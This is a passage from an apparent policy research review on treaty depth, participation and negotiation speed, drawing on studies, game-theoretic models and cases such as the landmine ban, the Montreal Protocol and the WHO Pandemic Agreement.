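Far fewer researchers have timed negotiations on other subjects. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) wrote that systematic empirical work was "seriously lacking". Their dataset covers the negotiation of 170 multilateral agreements across several issue areas and records how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states negotiated.

*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) analysed 168 agreements, including some on security. It reports that when an international organisation made the first proposal, talks on security agreements took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. This could help explain quick agreements such as the Chernobyl conventions, for which the IAEA had guidelines ready before the talks began. However, the study doesn't separate the effect of having a draft ready from the effect of the kinds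 of problem on which international organisations tend to take the lead.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2014) is the closest test of Fearon's prediction that governments bargain longer over lasting commitments. In a random sample of agreements across issue areas, those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements with one. But governments may put end dates on simpler or less important agreements, which would have been quicker to negotiate anyway. The result is also about how long commitments last rather than how much they require.

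No study appears to test whether deeper security or environmental treaties take longer to negotiate than shallow ones. The evidence that depth slows negotiations comes almost entirely from trade agreements. Trade is unusual in that two countries can gain from a deal even if every other country stays out, and governments can reuse large parts of earlier texts. Both are less often possible in arms control.

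### Does depth keep countries out?

Even if deep terms don't slow negotiations, they might reduce the number of countries willing to join. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. The researchers coded whether each text contained features such as numerical targets, monitoring or financial help, and compared this with the number of countries that had ratified it by 2006. They adjusted for older treaties having had more time to attract members.

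| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant at 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Treaties with numerical targets, the feature closest to depth, tended to have fewer members, but treaties with monitoring or enforcement provisions did not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments don't need to weaken treaties to attract members, and that financial help may offset the effect of strict targets. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, which had both targets and a fund for developing countries.

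The estimates for monitoring and enforcement are imprecise enough that either feature could still have reduced ratifications by about a fifth. Bernauer and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the provisions may have been too weak to deter countries, and that their yes-or-no coding doesn't distinguish strict inspection regimes from nominal ones. The very large estimate for assistance to developing countries probably reflects the kind of treaty that offers it. Negotiators include such help when they want nearly every country to join, so those treaties would have attracted more members than specialised ones even without it.

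Depth may also have caused problems during negotiation, before ratification began. Bernauer and colleagues could study only completed treaties, and they accept that the hardest problems may never have led to one. They think they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, because negotiators may already have weakened the demands to attract members. Counting ratifications also gives every country equal weight, so the absence of a key country, such as the United States from the Kyoto Protocol, lowers the total by only one.

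Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) gives a theoretical reason why the conflict might be avoidable. In Gilligan's model, adding members makes an agreement shallower only if everyone has to adopt the same policy, because a reluctant country then lowers the common standard. If the agreement can set different levels for different members, the others can keep their demanding commitments while the reluctant country accepts a weaker one. There is some support for this in the random sample of agreements used for the study of end dates, where Bearce and colleagues report that agreements with deeper terms on paper tended to have more members.

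Their own research is about what happens to an institution as it grows. They compared trade between pairs of countries before and after both had joined, using data from 1948 to 2012 and allowing for yearly changes in each country's overall trade. By their main estimates, belonging to the GATT raised trade between two members by about 20 percent when it had ten effective members. The effect was no longer distinguishable from zero once membership passed about 60, around 1964. For the WTO, the effect fell from about 48 percent with 98 members in 1995 to no measurable effect with about 148 in 2005. In the published version, Bearce and Eldredge also conclude that the two institutions became less effective at promoting trade as they grew.

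Those results depend on the statistical method. When Bearce and colleagues used a method that keeps pairs of countries with no trade, the decline remained for the WTO but not for the GATT, which then seemed to have little effect at any size. The effect of membership could also have faded because governments were moving from tariffs to other forms of protection throughout the period, rather than because of growth.

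Bearce and colleagues blame deciding by consensus. Under the GATT, any government could block a new rule, and one that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Each new member therefore added another possible veto. They think a large membership can still agree on deeper rules, because the Uruguay Round produced them with more than a hundred governments taking part. In their account, closing that deal took heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community.

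## What is gained and lost when major powers stay out?

If negotiators go ahead without a government that would block or weaken a text, the remaining countries may finish sooner and accept stricter terms, but the absent government stays free to act as before. How much this matters depends on that government's share of the problem and on whether the agreement changes its behaviour even though it hasn't joined.

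### Why countries stay out

No world government can make a state join a treaty, so joining has to be in each member's own interest. Economists call a treaty that meets this test self-enforcing. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) uses a model to study what such a treaty can achieve. Each country in the model either cuts its pollution or doesn't. A cut costs the country c and benefits every country, itself included, by b. Because c is larger than b, no country would cut alone.

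If k countries form a treaty and all cut, each member gets kb − c. They will cut only if k is at least c/b, and the treaty ends up with the smallest whole number of members that meets this condition. At that size, each member knows that the others will stop cutting if it leaves. In a larger treaty, a member could leave, save c and lose only b.

The table applies this rule to two invented problems, each with 100 countries and a b of 1.

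| | Cheap cuts (c = 2.5) | Expensive cuts (c = 99.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 3 | 100 |
| Net gain per member | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain per outsider | 3 | No outsiders |
| Total gain | 292.5 | 50 |
| Total gain if all 100 countries cut | 9,750 | 50 |

The cheap cuts would be worth 9,750 if every country made them, but only three countries join the treaty, which delivers 3 percent of that. All 100 countries join the treaty for the expensive cuts, because a single departure would bring it down, but the world gains only 50. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can hold about 200 countries together only when cooperation brings small gains.

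So when a major power stays out, hasty negotiation is not necessarily the reason. When cuts are cheap, the 97 countries outside the agreement do better than its members, and another year of talks would not change that.

The model treats all countries as identical, but the departure of one large polluter could end a treaty that would survive losing several small ones. It also assumes that a country thinking of leaving looks only one step ahead. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes a related model in which only three countries join if each looks one step ahead. If they expect one departure to set off others, groups of 5, 8, 13 or 20 can also be stable.

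Chayes and Chayes disagree with Downs and colleagues over whether treaties need punishments, and Barrett uses his model to address the dispute. He assumes, as Chayes and Chayes do, that every member keeps its promises, and finds that deep cooperation can still fail because too few countries join. He considers compliance easier to secure than participation. A member that cheats will at worst pollute as much as it would outside the treaty, so a threat that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure. Other countries adjust their own efforts at once when a country refuses to join, but they don't respond to cheating until they notice it.

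### Modest terms and more members

If strict terms keep countries out, weaker ones may achieve more in total. Harstad shows this with a model in which each member's contribution reflects the other members' interests with weight w. At w = 1, those interests count as much as the member's own, and the treaty is as deep as its members could want. A lower w means a shallower treaty. Up to 1 + 2/w countries will join, and each contributes w times the number of other members, in units chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

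| Weight on other members (w) | Members | Contribution per member | Total contribution | Net gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |

Each member contributes the same amount in all three rows. A low weight makes countries less generous towards each partner, but they have more partners, and the two effects cancel out.

This works only while there are more countries worth attracting. If only five countries matter, lowering w from 0.5 to 0.1 adds no members, and the total contribution falls from 10 to 2. If those five would join whatever the terms, the strictest of the three options is best, with a total contribution of 20. Harstad concludes that broad but shallow agreements suit problems with many important potential members, few of them committed in advance. He adds that a treaty can sometimes avoid the choice between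 breadth and depth by requiring more of eager countries than of reluctant ones, a solution Gilligan also proposes.

Barrett reached a similar conclusion about treaties that require everyone to take part. In a 2002 article, he showed that countries often do better with such a consensus treaty, even though its terms must be mild enough to keep them all in. The result depends on relaxing the usual assumption about how rationally countries behave.

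Governments may also join treaties for reasons that have little to do with other countries. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model governments that want their successors to protect the environment but would rather not pay for it themselves. A treaty lets them commit those successors. By their formula, if each government discounts everything after the present by an extra 20 percent, and a unit of foreign pollution does a tenth as much harm as a unit of its own, a deep treaty can have up to eight members instead of three. For a problem like climate change, where emissions do the same harm wherever they occur, the limit stays at three.

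### How much of the activity is covered

An agreement's direct effect is the size of the cut multiplied by the share of the activity covered. A 50 percent cut covering 40 percent of an activity removes 20 percent of the total, while a 20 percent cut covering 90 percent removes 18 percent. The narrow agreement is slightly better, but only if countries outside it don't change what they do.

| Agreement | What happens next | Total reduction |
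|---|---|---|
| 50% cut, 40% covered | Outsiders carry on as before | 20% |
| 50% cut, 40% covered | A quarter of the gain is displaced to outsiders | 15% |
| 50% cut, 40% covered | Outsiders cut by a tenth of their own accord | 26% |
| 20% cut, 90% covered | All members comply | 18% |
| 20% cut, 90% covered | Members deliver half of what they promised | 9% |

The narrow agreement achieves less than the broad one once displacement exceeds a tenth of the gain. But a country that joined a broad agreement because the terms were easy may not keep even those. The arithmetic also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the activity. If one outsider could cause most of the damage alone, covering 90 percent of the activity might achieve very little.

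Climate policy is the standard example. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for 37 countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 won the consent of 195 states by letting each choose its own target. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether states agreed only because Paris required very little, and noted that many countries had missed similar promises over the previous 25 years. The newest pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, while a path back to 1.5°C of warming requires 45 percent, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reposts a summary by the UN Environment Programme. Current policies fall short of the pledges and would lead to 2.8°C of warming, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C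 Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a conference paper, compared countries that had binding Kyoto targets with a weighted average of countries that did not, and found no effect on emissions after adjusting for wealth and democracy. It also found no effect for Paris, but that test compared countries with strict pledges to countries with loose ones, so it would have missed any effect on both groups.

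Members can also make it expensive to stay out. The same conference paper did find an effect for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolant gases that warm the climate. Countries with the strictest obligations cut their HFC emissions by about 12 percent of their 1990 level. The paper attributes this to the protocol's trade restrictions, which hurt countries that stay out or break the rules without hurting the rest. But the European Union had ordered its own HFC cuts before Kigali, so the treaty may account for only part of the reduction.

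### The 1997 ban on landmines

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on or near them, and they can remain dangerous for decades after a war. In May 1996, governments meeting under a UN convention on conventional weapons tightened the rules for using mines but did not ban them. The governments decided by consensus, so any military power that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban.

Canada then took the issue elsewhere. In October 1996, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return by December 1997 to sign a full ban. Austria drafted a text, and governments discussed it at meetings in the first half of 1997 and formally negotiated the final version in Oslo from 1 to 18 September. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that 122 countries signed on 3 and 4 December. This was about 14 months after Axworthy's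 invitation.

In Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle any disputed point. The United States attended and asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay for some obligations. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

The Mine Ban Treaty was negotiated quickly, yet it is legally binding and demanding. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their mined land, though they can ask for more time to finish clearance. The negotiators got these terms quickly because they were willing to go ahead without the United States. Waiting for its consent would probably have produced something closer to the 1996 rules, a shallower agreement that exists alongside the treaty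 and that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all later accepted.

The ban was deeper for some members than for others. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign that pressed for the treaty, found that 94 of the 166 members at the time had finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Most of the others had none to destroy. Some of the destroyed mines were old, and armies would eventually have scrapped them anyway.

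### Mines inside and outside the treaty

The table summarises the Monitor's findings, most of which cover mid-2024 to October 2025.

| | Members | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Growing signs of use by Ukraine; Thailand accused Cambodia, which denied it | Extensive use by Russia and Myanmar; reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders |
| Production | Signs that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making mines | 12 countries listed as producers, of which India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be active |
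| Trade | Ukraine, as the recipient of American mines | Two American transfers to Ukraine, announced in late 2024; Iran advertised mines for export |
| Stockpiles | More than 55 million mines destroyed; Greece and Ukraine long past their deadlines | Millions of mines still in storage |

The last entry comes from DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026), which does not break the figure down by country. The campaign has published estimates that put Russia's stockpile alone at about 26 million mines, nearly half as many as the members have destroyed in total.

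Members have mostly kept to the mine ban, and the clearest exception is a country fighting off an invasion. But the difference between members and non-members does not measure the treaty's effect, because countries that expected to need mines were less likely to join.

Casualties are an even less reliable guide. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine clearance charity MAG, reports that mines and unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. According to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), 1,891 of them were in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. Neither country has joined the treaty, and together they account for half the total. But in Syria, people returning home after the civil war were often hurt by weapons left over from the fighting, which a ban on new mines would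 not have removed.

Much of the harm also comes from groups that can't join a treaty between states. Armed groups used antipersonnel mines in ten member countries during the Monitor's reporting period. In 2024, improvised mines, which such groups often make, caused about a third of all recorded casualties.

### Withdrawals and American policy

For more than 25 years no country left the treaty. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would, citing the threat from Russia. Global Rift reports that all five have now left, and that Poland was the last, on 20 February 2026. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026), an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, reports that the country now plans to acquire a million.

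Ukraine cannot leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. Instead, it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

The treaty had 164 members in 2024. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have since joined and five countries have left, which brings the total to 162. This small drop understates what the treaty has lost, because the countries that left are among those with the most reason to want mines.

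The United States has changed its policy several times without joining the treaty. President Obama limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then approved the transfers to Ukraine in 2024, which the Monitor describes as an apparent reversal of a 1992 moratorium on exports. According to press reports in December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's limits and ordered a new policy that would give commanders more freedom to use mines. A government outside a treaty can drop its own limits without notice, whereas Finland and Poland had to wait six months for their withdrawals to take effect.

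### A nuclear ban without nuclear powers

Supporters of nuclear disarmament copied the method twenty years later. Negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons opened at the UN in New York on 27 March 2017 and ended on 7 July, after about four weeks of meetings. In the final vote, 122 states supported the text, the Netherlands opposed it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part.

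The treaty is binding, has been in force since January 2021, and bans nuclear weapons completely. But it covers none of the world's warheads, so it removes none. It also requires little change from most of its members, which had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Members of the mine ban, by contrast, had tens of millions of mines to destroy. The nuclear ban therefore better fits the claim that speed comes from leaving out the states that matter.

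Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons knew that the nuclear powers would stay away. They hoped to make the weapons harder to defend in public and harder to finance, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that produce them. But the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise their arsenals, and losing some private investors seems unlikely to stop governments that pay for the weapons out of taxes.

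### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement is a useful comparison because it was negotiated slowly. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, began in early 2022 and settled the text in April 2025. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it on 20 May 2025. After more than three years of talks, the hardest question was still unresolved and a key holdout remained outside the agreement.

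The open question was how to share pathogens and the products made from them. Under the agreement's outline, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. In return, participating drug companies would offer the WHO a fifth of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced, donating at least half of that share. Poorer countries wanted firm guarantees that they would receive these products, while richer countries with large drug industries worried about discouraging research. The negotiators left the details to an annex, which the assembly asked for by May 2026.

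Postponing the annex let governments announce an agreement before it could take effect. No country can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement binds no one until 60 countries ratify it. The WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and still took 21 months from adoption to enter into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would not have entered into force before 2028 even if the annex had been finished on schedule.

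The United States left the talks before they ended, when President Trump ordered the country on 20 January 2025 to withdraw from the WHO and stop negotiating the agreement. The withdrawal from the WHO took effect a year later. The United States matters more here than its share of the world's population would suggest, because companies such as Pfizer and Moderna are based there. The planned system relies on contracts between the WHO and manufacturers, so American companies could still take part voluntarily. But the US government would have no duty under the agreement to encourage them or to let their products leave the country in an emergency.

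Faster talks might have ended before the change of government in Washington. But President Biden would have struggled to get a treaty through the Senate, and President Trump could have withdrawn from an agreement that didn't need the Senate's consent.

### Can a ban change countries outside it?

Supporters of the mine ban believe it changed the behaviour of countries that never joined. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits it with a drop in production and a "virtual end to transfers" of antipersonnel mines. Stigma could explain this, if governments come to see a weapon as shameful and avoid being caught using it. The market could too, because once more than 160 countries could no longer buy mines, even manufacturers in countries that never joined had few customers left. A large market can have a similar effect through its own laws, as when EU rules apply to foreign AI companies. MAG (2026) says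 the mine ban also inspired the 2008 convention on cluster munitions.

The United States is the best evidence for this view. It has hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2024 it was still among the three largest donors to mine clearance. Yet its export moratorium began five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused it. At most, the treaty made the moratorium more embarrassing to abandon. The same public campaign may have produced both the moratorium and the treaty. Human Rights Watch helped found that campaign, and one of its staff edited the Monitor's 2024 report, so its account of the treaty's success is not neutral.

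Sceptics would reply that the members restricted themselves while the countries most likely to use mines did not. Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine since its invasion in February 2022. In 2023 it also became the first country to vote against the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Landmine Monitor (2024). Before then, even governments that rejected the ban had avoided opposing it openly. This suggests that the stigma had some effect, but Russia ignored it once it saw a military use for mines.

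The two views are easier to reconcile if stigma works mainly when a weapon has limited value to the country giving it up. The United States had other ways to defend its forces, so it gave up little. Russia and Myanmar were fighting wars in which they thought mines would help. Outsiders may therefore have used fewer mines in peaceful years, then more when they had the most reason to use them. Membership was not a complete safeguard either. The five countries that left the treaty all border Russia and had come to see the ban as dangerous. But the threat alone does not explain their decision, because Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in.

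## Which fast, shallow agreements were strengthened later, and which were not?

Governments can make a shallow agreement stricter later, so a weak first text may do little lasting harm. In three of the six cases below, governments built on the first agreement. They greatly strengthened the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, and they kept improving the hotline between Washington and Moscow. They did much less with the other three: the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the two nuclear accident conventions that followed Chernobyl.

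| Agreement | Time to an agreed text | First terms | Early members | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About 9 months | Halve CFC use by 1998 | 60 by mid-1990 | Full phase-out, more chemicals, a fund |
| FATF, 1989 | About 9 months | 40 nonbinding recommendations | 16 | Wider rules, peer review, public lists |
| Hotline, 1963 | About 6 months | One telegraph line with a radio backup | 2 | Satellite links, fax, risk reduction centres |
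| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 10 days, after six years of other talks | No tests above ground, in space or under water | 3 negotiators, then open to all | Text unchanged, separate treaties on underground tests |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 2 years | A full ban without inspections | Open to all | Voluntary-style data exchanges, no inspections |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | About 4 months | Warn neighbours and help on request | Open to all | Texts unchanged, better practical arrangements |

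The Biological Weapons Convention was quick only if counted from March 1971, when the Soviet Union agreed to separate biological from chemical weapons. Britain had proposed a draft in July 1969, but the Soviet Union had refused that separation. After the Soviet Union agreed, the two superpowers presented identical drafts within about four months.

### Three agreements that grew

Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol opened in December 1986 and ended on 16 September 1987. The negotiations could also be dated from May 1985, when the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) decided to hold a conference on the subject. According to UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), 55 states took part in the final conference, which lasted three days and started from the seventh revision of the draft.

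The Montreal Protocol covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries agreed to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to half from mid-1998. They agreed only to freeze their halon consumption. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years longer.

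In June 1990 the members met in London and replaced this schedule. The table shows the CFC consumption each version allowed an industrial country, as a percentage of its 1986 level. The later figures come from UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

| Period | 1987 terms | 1990 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1993 to end of 1994 | 80 | 100 |
| 1995 and 1996 | 80 | 50 |
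| 1997 to mid-1998 | 80 | 15 |
| Mid-1998 to end of 1999 | 50 | 15 |
| From 2000 | 50 | 0 |

The London schedule was looser at first because it dropped the 20 percent cut due in 1993. But from mid-1993 to the end of 1999 it allowed a country to use 2.95 times its 1986 consumption in total, 38 percent less than the 4.75 times allowed under the original terms. From 2000 it allowed nothing, apart from some extra production to supply developing countries. In 1992 the members brought the phase-out forward again, to 1996.

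These figures probably overstate how much the London meeting changed. Many delegates from industrial countries said at the meeting that their national programmes were already well ahead of the protocol's dates, and some wanted to end CFC use by 1997. Part of the new schedule therefore recorded what governments already planned. Downs and colleagues made the same objection to the original protocol.

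FATF began with less legal force but followed a similar course. The G7 countries set it up at a summit in July 1989 and invited eight other countries to join (FATF, 1990), which made 16 members with the European Commission. They published 40 recommendations the following April. The *White paper on crime 2011*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, lists the main ones, including making it a crime to launder drug money and requiring banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions.

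The members widened and tightened the recommendations in 1996 and 2003. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 they added eight more on the financing of terrorism, and later a ninth. They also began to review one another's laws and to name countries that fell short. In February 2010, at the request of the G20, FATF identified 28 jurisdictions with serious weaknesses. Twenty of them had promised in writing to fix the problems by June, according to FATF's twentieth-anniversary brochure (FATF 2010).

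Reforms promised in writing may not be carried out, and an anniversary brochure is unlikely to include many failures. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to say whether FATF's rules have reduced it. But the rules have clearly changed what banks and governments do. In most countries, opening a bank account now involves identity checks that FATF recommends, even though its recommendations are still not binding under international law.

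The hotline is a more modest case. The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed better communication between leaders in 1962, but the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the United States proposed the link as a separate measure in a paper of 12 December. The two countries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) on 20 June. It required each government to keep its end of the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but did not require either government to send any.

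Both governments used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when the United States explained the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. They agreed to add two satellite circuits in 1971, but these did not work until 1978. The United States proposed a second upgrade in May 1983, and four rounds of talks ended in July 1984 with an agreement to add fax machines (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*, 1984).

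In 1987 the two governments created a second channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, for routine messages between officials. Formal negotiations took just three days of meetings, on 13 January and 3 and 4 May, after two rounds of informal talks the year before (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 1987). The agreement let them add new kinds of notification later. By 1997 the American centre was handling messages under nearly 20 agreements, on conventional and chemical weapons as well as nuclear ones, and in 2013 they added cyber incidents.

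This growth was partly in the number of messages rather than in depth. Faster equipment doesn't oblige a government to disclose anything, and other treaties require most of the messages the centres exchange. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the American centre exchanged about 5,000 messages in 2022. About two fifths of them concerned New START, the treaty that then limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. The channel could continue without the treaty, but with far fewer messages.

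Gottemoeller, who was also the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov think the centres have reduced the risk of accidental war, though they admit there is little public evidence. Their best example is from 11 September 2001, when the United States used the link to tell Russia that the higher American alert level was not directed at it. They contrast this with 1995, when Norway notified Russia's foreign ministry before launching a research rocket. The notice never reached the defence ministry, whose early warning system detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. A notice through the Russian centre might have prevented this, but Norway had no arrangement to use it.

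### Three that changed little

On the day the hotline agreement was signed in Geneva, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. One, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, came within seven weeks. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and had its text ready by 25 July.

The treaty was more demanding than the hotline, since all three countries had been testing weapons in the atmosphere. It largely ended their atmospheric tests and the resulting radioactive fallout. But they moved their testing underground, where the treaty allowed it, and about two thirds of all American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after the treaty. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

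Later limits on testing came through separate treaties. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but that treaty did not take effect until 1990. The 1996 treaty banning all tests has never entered into force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and several have refused. Both superpowers had already stopped testing by the end of 1992. The 1963 treaty did not obviously make the later ones easier to reach, and it may have delayed them. Fallout had been the main reason for public alarm about testing, so removing it removed much of the pressure for a full ban.

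The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. This is formally a deep commitment, but the convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union signed and then built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

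Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to make compliance easier to check. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year about laboratories and disease outbreaks, although many countries don't submit it. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to facilities. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing American biodefence work and commercial secrets. Members started a new working group on compliance and verification in 2022, and President Trump proposed an AI-based verification system at the UN in September 2025, but the convention still has no inspectors. It has close to 190 members, so low membership can't be the reason.

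The texts of the 1986 nuclear accident conventions are also unchanged. They still leave out nuclear weapons accidents and let each government decide whether a release is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident there. The amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so Russia might not have had to report a release even if it knew of one.

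The IAEA has improved how the conventions work in practice by running an online system for emergency messages and a register of the experts and equipment that countries can offer. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, members adopted a nonbinding action plan on nuclear safety. Governments have strengthened the response to accidents more than the obligation to disclose them.

### Changing the terms without a new treaty

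The Montreal Protocol made it unusually easy to tighten its limits. Members could set stricter limits for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The new limits would bind all members, even those who had voted against them, six months after formal notice, without ratification by any parliament. The planned 50 percent cut was also hard to cancel, because that required a two-thirds vote from countries representing two thirds of consumption.

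The negotiators designed these rules because they expected to need them. According to UNEP's record of one of the 1987 sessions, the chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, argued that the talks could not settle in detail what should happen ten or more years later, and that members should revisit those decisions as more evidence became available. This approach let governments agree before settling how far the cuts would eventually go.

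The rule was weaker than it looks. It didn't cover new chemicals or the fund that members created in London. Those changes needed a formal amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The members also reached consensus in London, so nobody was outvoted. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, but they may have agreed anyway.

Amending the Limited Test Ban Treaty requires a majority of all members, including the United States, Britain and Russia (originally the Soviet Union). In January 1991 a group of nonaligned countries used this procedure to call a conference on turning the treaty into a full test ban. The United States and Britain opposed the change, so it could not pass. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention usually decide by consensus, which lets a single government block a stronger text.

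The voting rule probably does not explain why some agreements were strengthened and others were not. The United States and the Soviet Union could each veto changes to both the hotline and the test ban, yet they upgraded the hotline three times between 1971 and 1988 and left the test ban unchanged. This is the closest comparison among the six cases, because the same two governments signed both agreements in the same summer. The difference is more likely to come from what each change would have required them to give up. Better hotline equipment did not interfere with anyone's plans, whereas a full test ban would have stopped both countries from testing new warheads.

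The hotline changes also took effect as soon as officials signed them, without ratification. That probably saved time, but it doesn't explain why the two governments wanted the changes. Governments may choose easy procedures partly because they already expect to tighten the terms.

### Penalties and payments for outsiders

The Montreal Protocol's members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of its entry into force. From 1993, an industrial country that exported CFCs to a non-member would have to count them toward its own consumption, leaving less for its factories. Developing-country members could no longer export them to non-members at all. A non-member could avoid the import ban by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

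These rules made it less attractive to stay out and harder for production to move abroad. FATF's lists have a similar effect without legal force. Banks treat listed countries as risky, so people and companies there may face slower or more expensive payments. The other four agreements have no comparable penalties. France, for example, could test nuclear weapons above ground without losing trade.

The effect of penalties on India and China is hard to isolate because both countries joined the Montreal Protocol after its members had also agreed to provide financial help. Neither had joined when the London meeting opened, although members already produced and consumed more than 90 percent of the chemicals the protocol controlled. Tolba, UNEP's executive director, warned that the agreement would mean little without newly industrialising countries, two of which had over a third of the world's people.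 In London, the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries meet the extra costs. India's delegate then said that the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend signing it. China's delegate made a similar promise. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The two governments had not joined under the trade rules alone by June 1990, which suggests that money mattered. But the import ban was only a few months old, the export rules had not started, and both governments could see that staying out would become more expensive. The fund and the penalties therefore each gave them a reason to join at almost the same time. The penalties may also have made payments easier to obtain by making membership important. Britain offered at least $9 million for the first three years, and up to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

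Penalties for non-members would have done little to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, because its worst known violator was a member and the main difficulty was detecting the violation.

### Scientific review and falling costs

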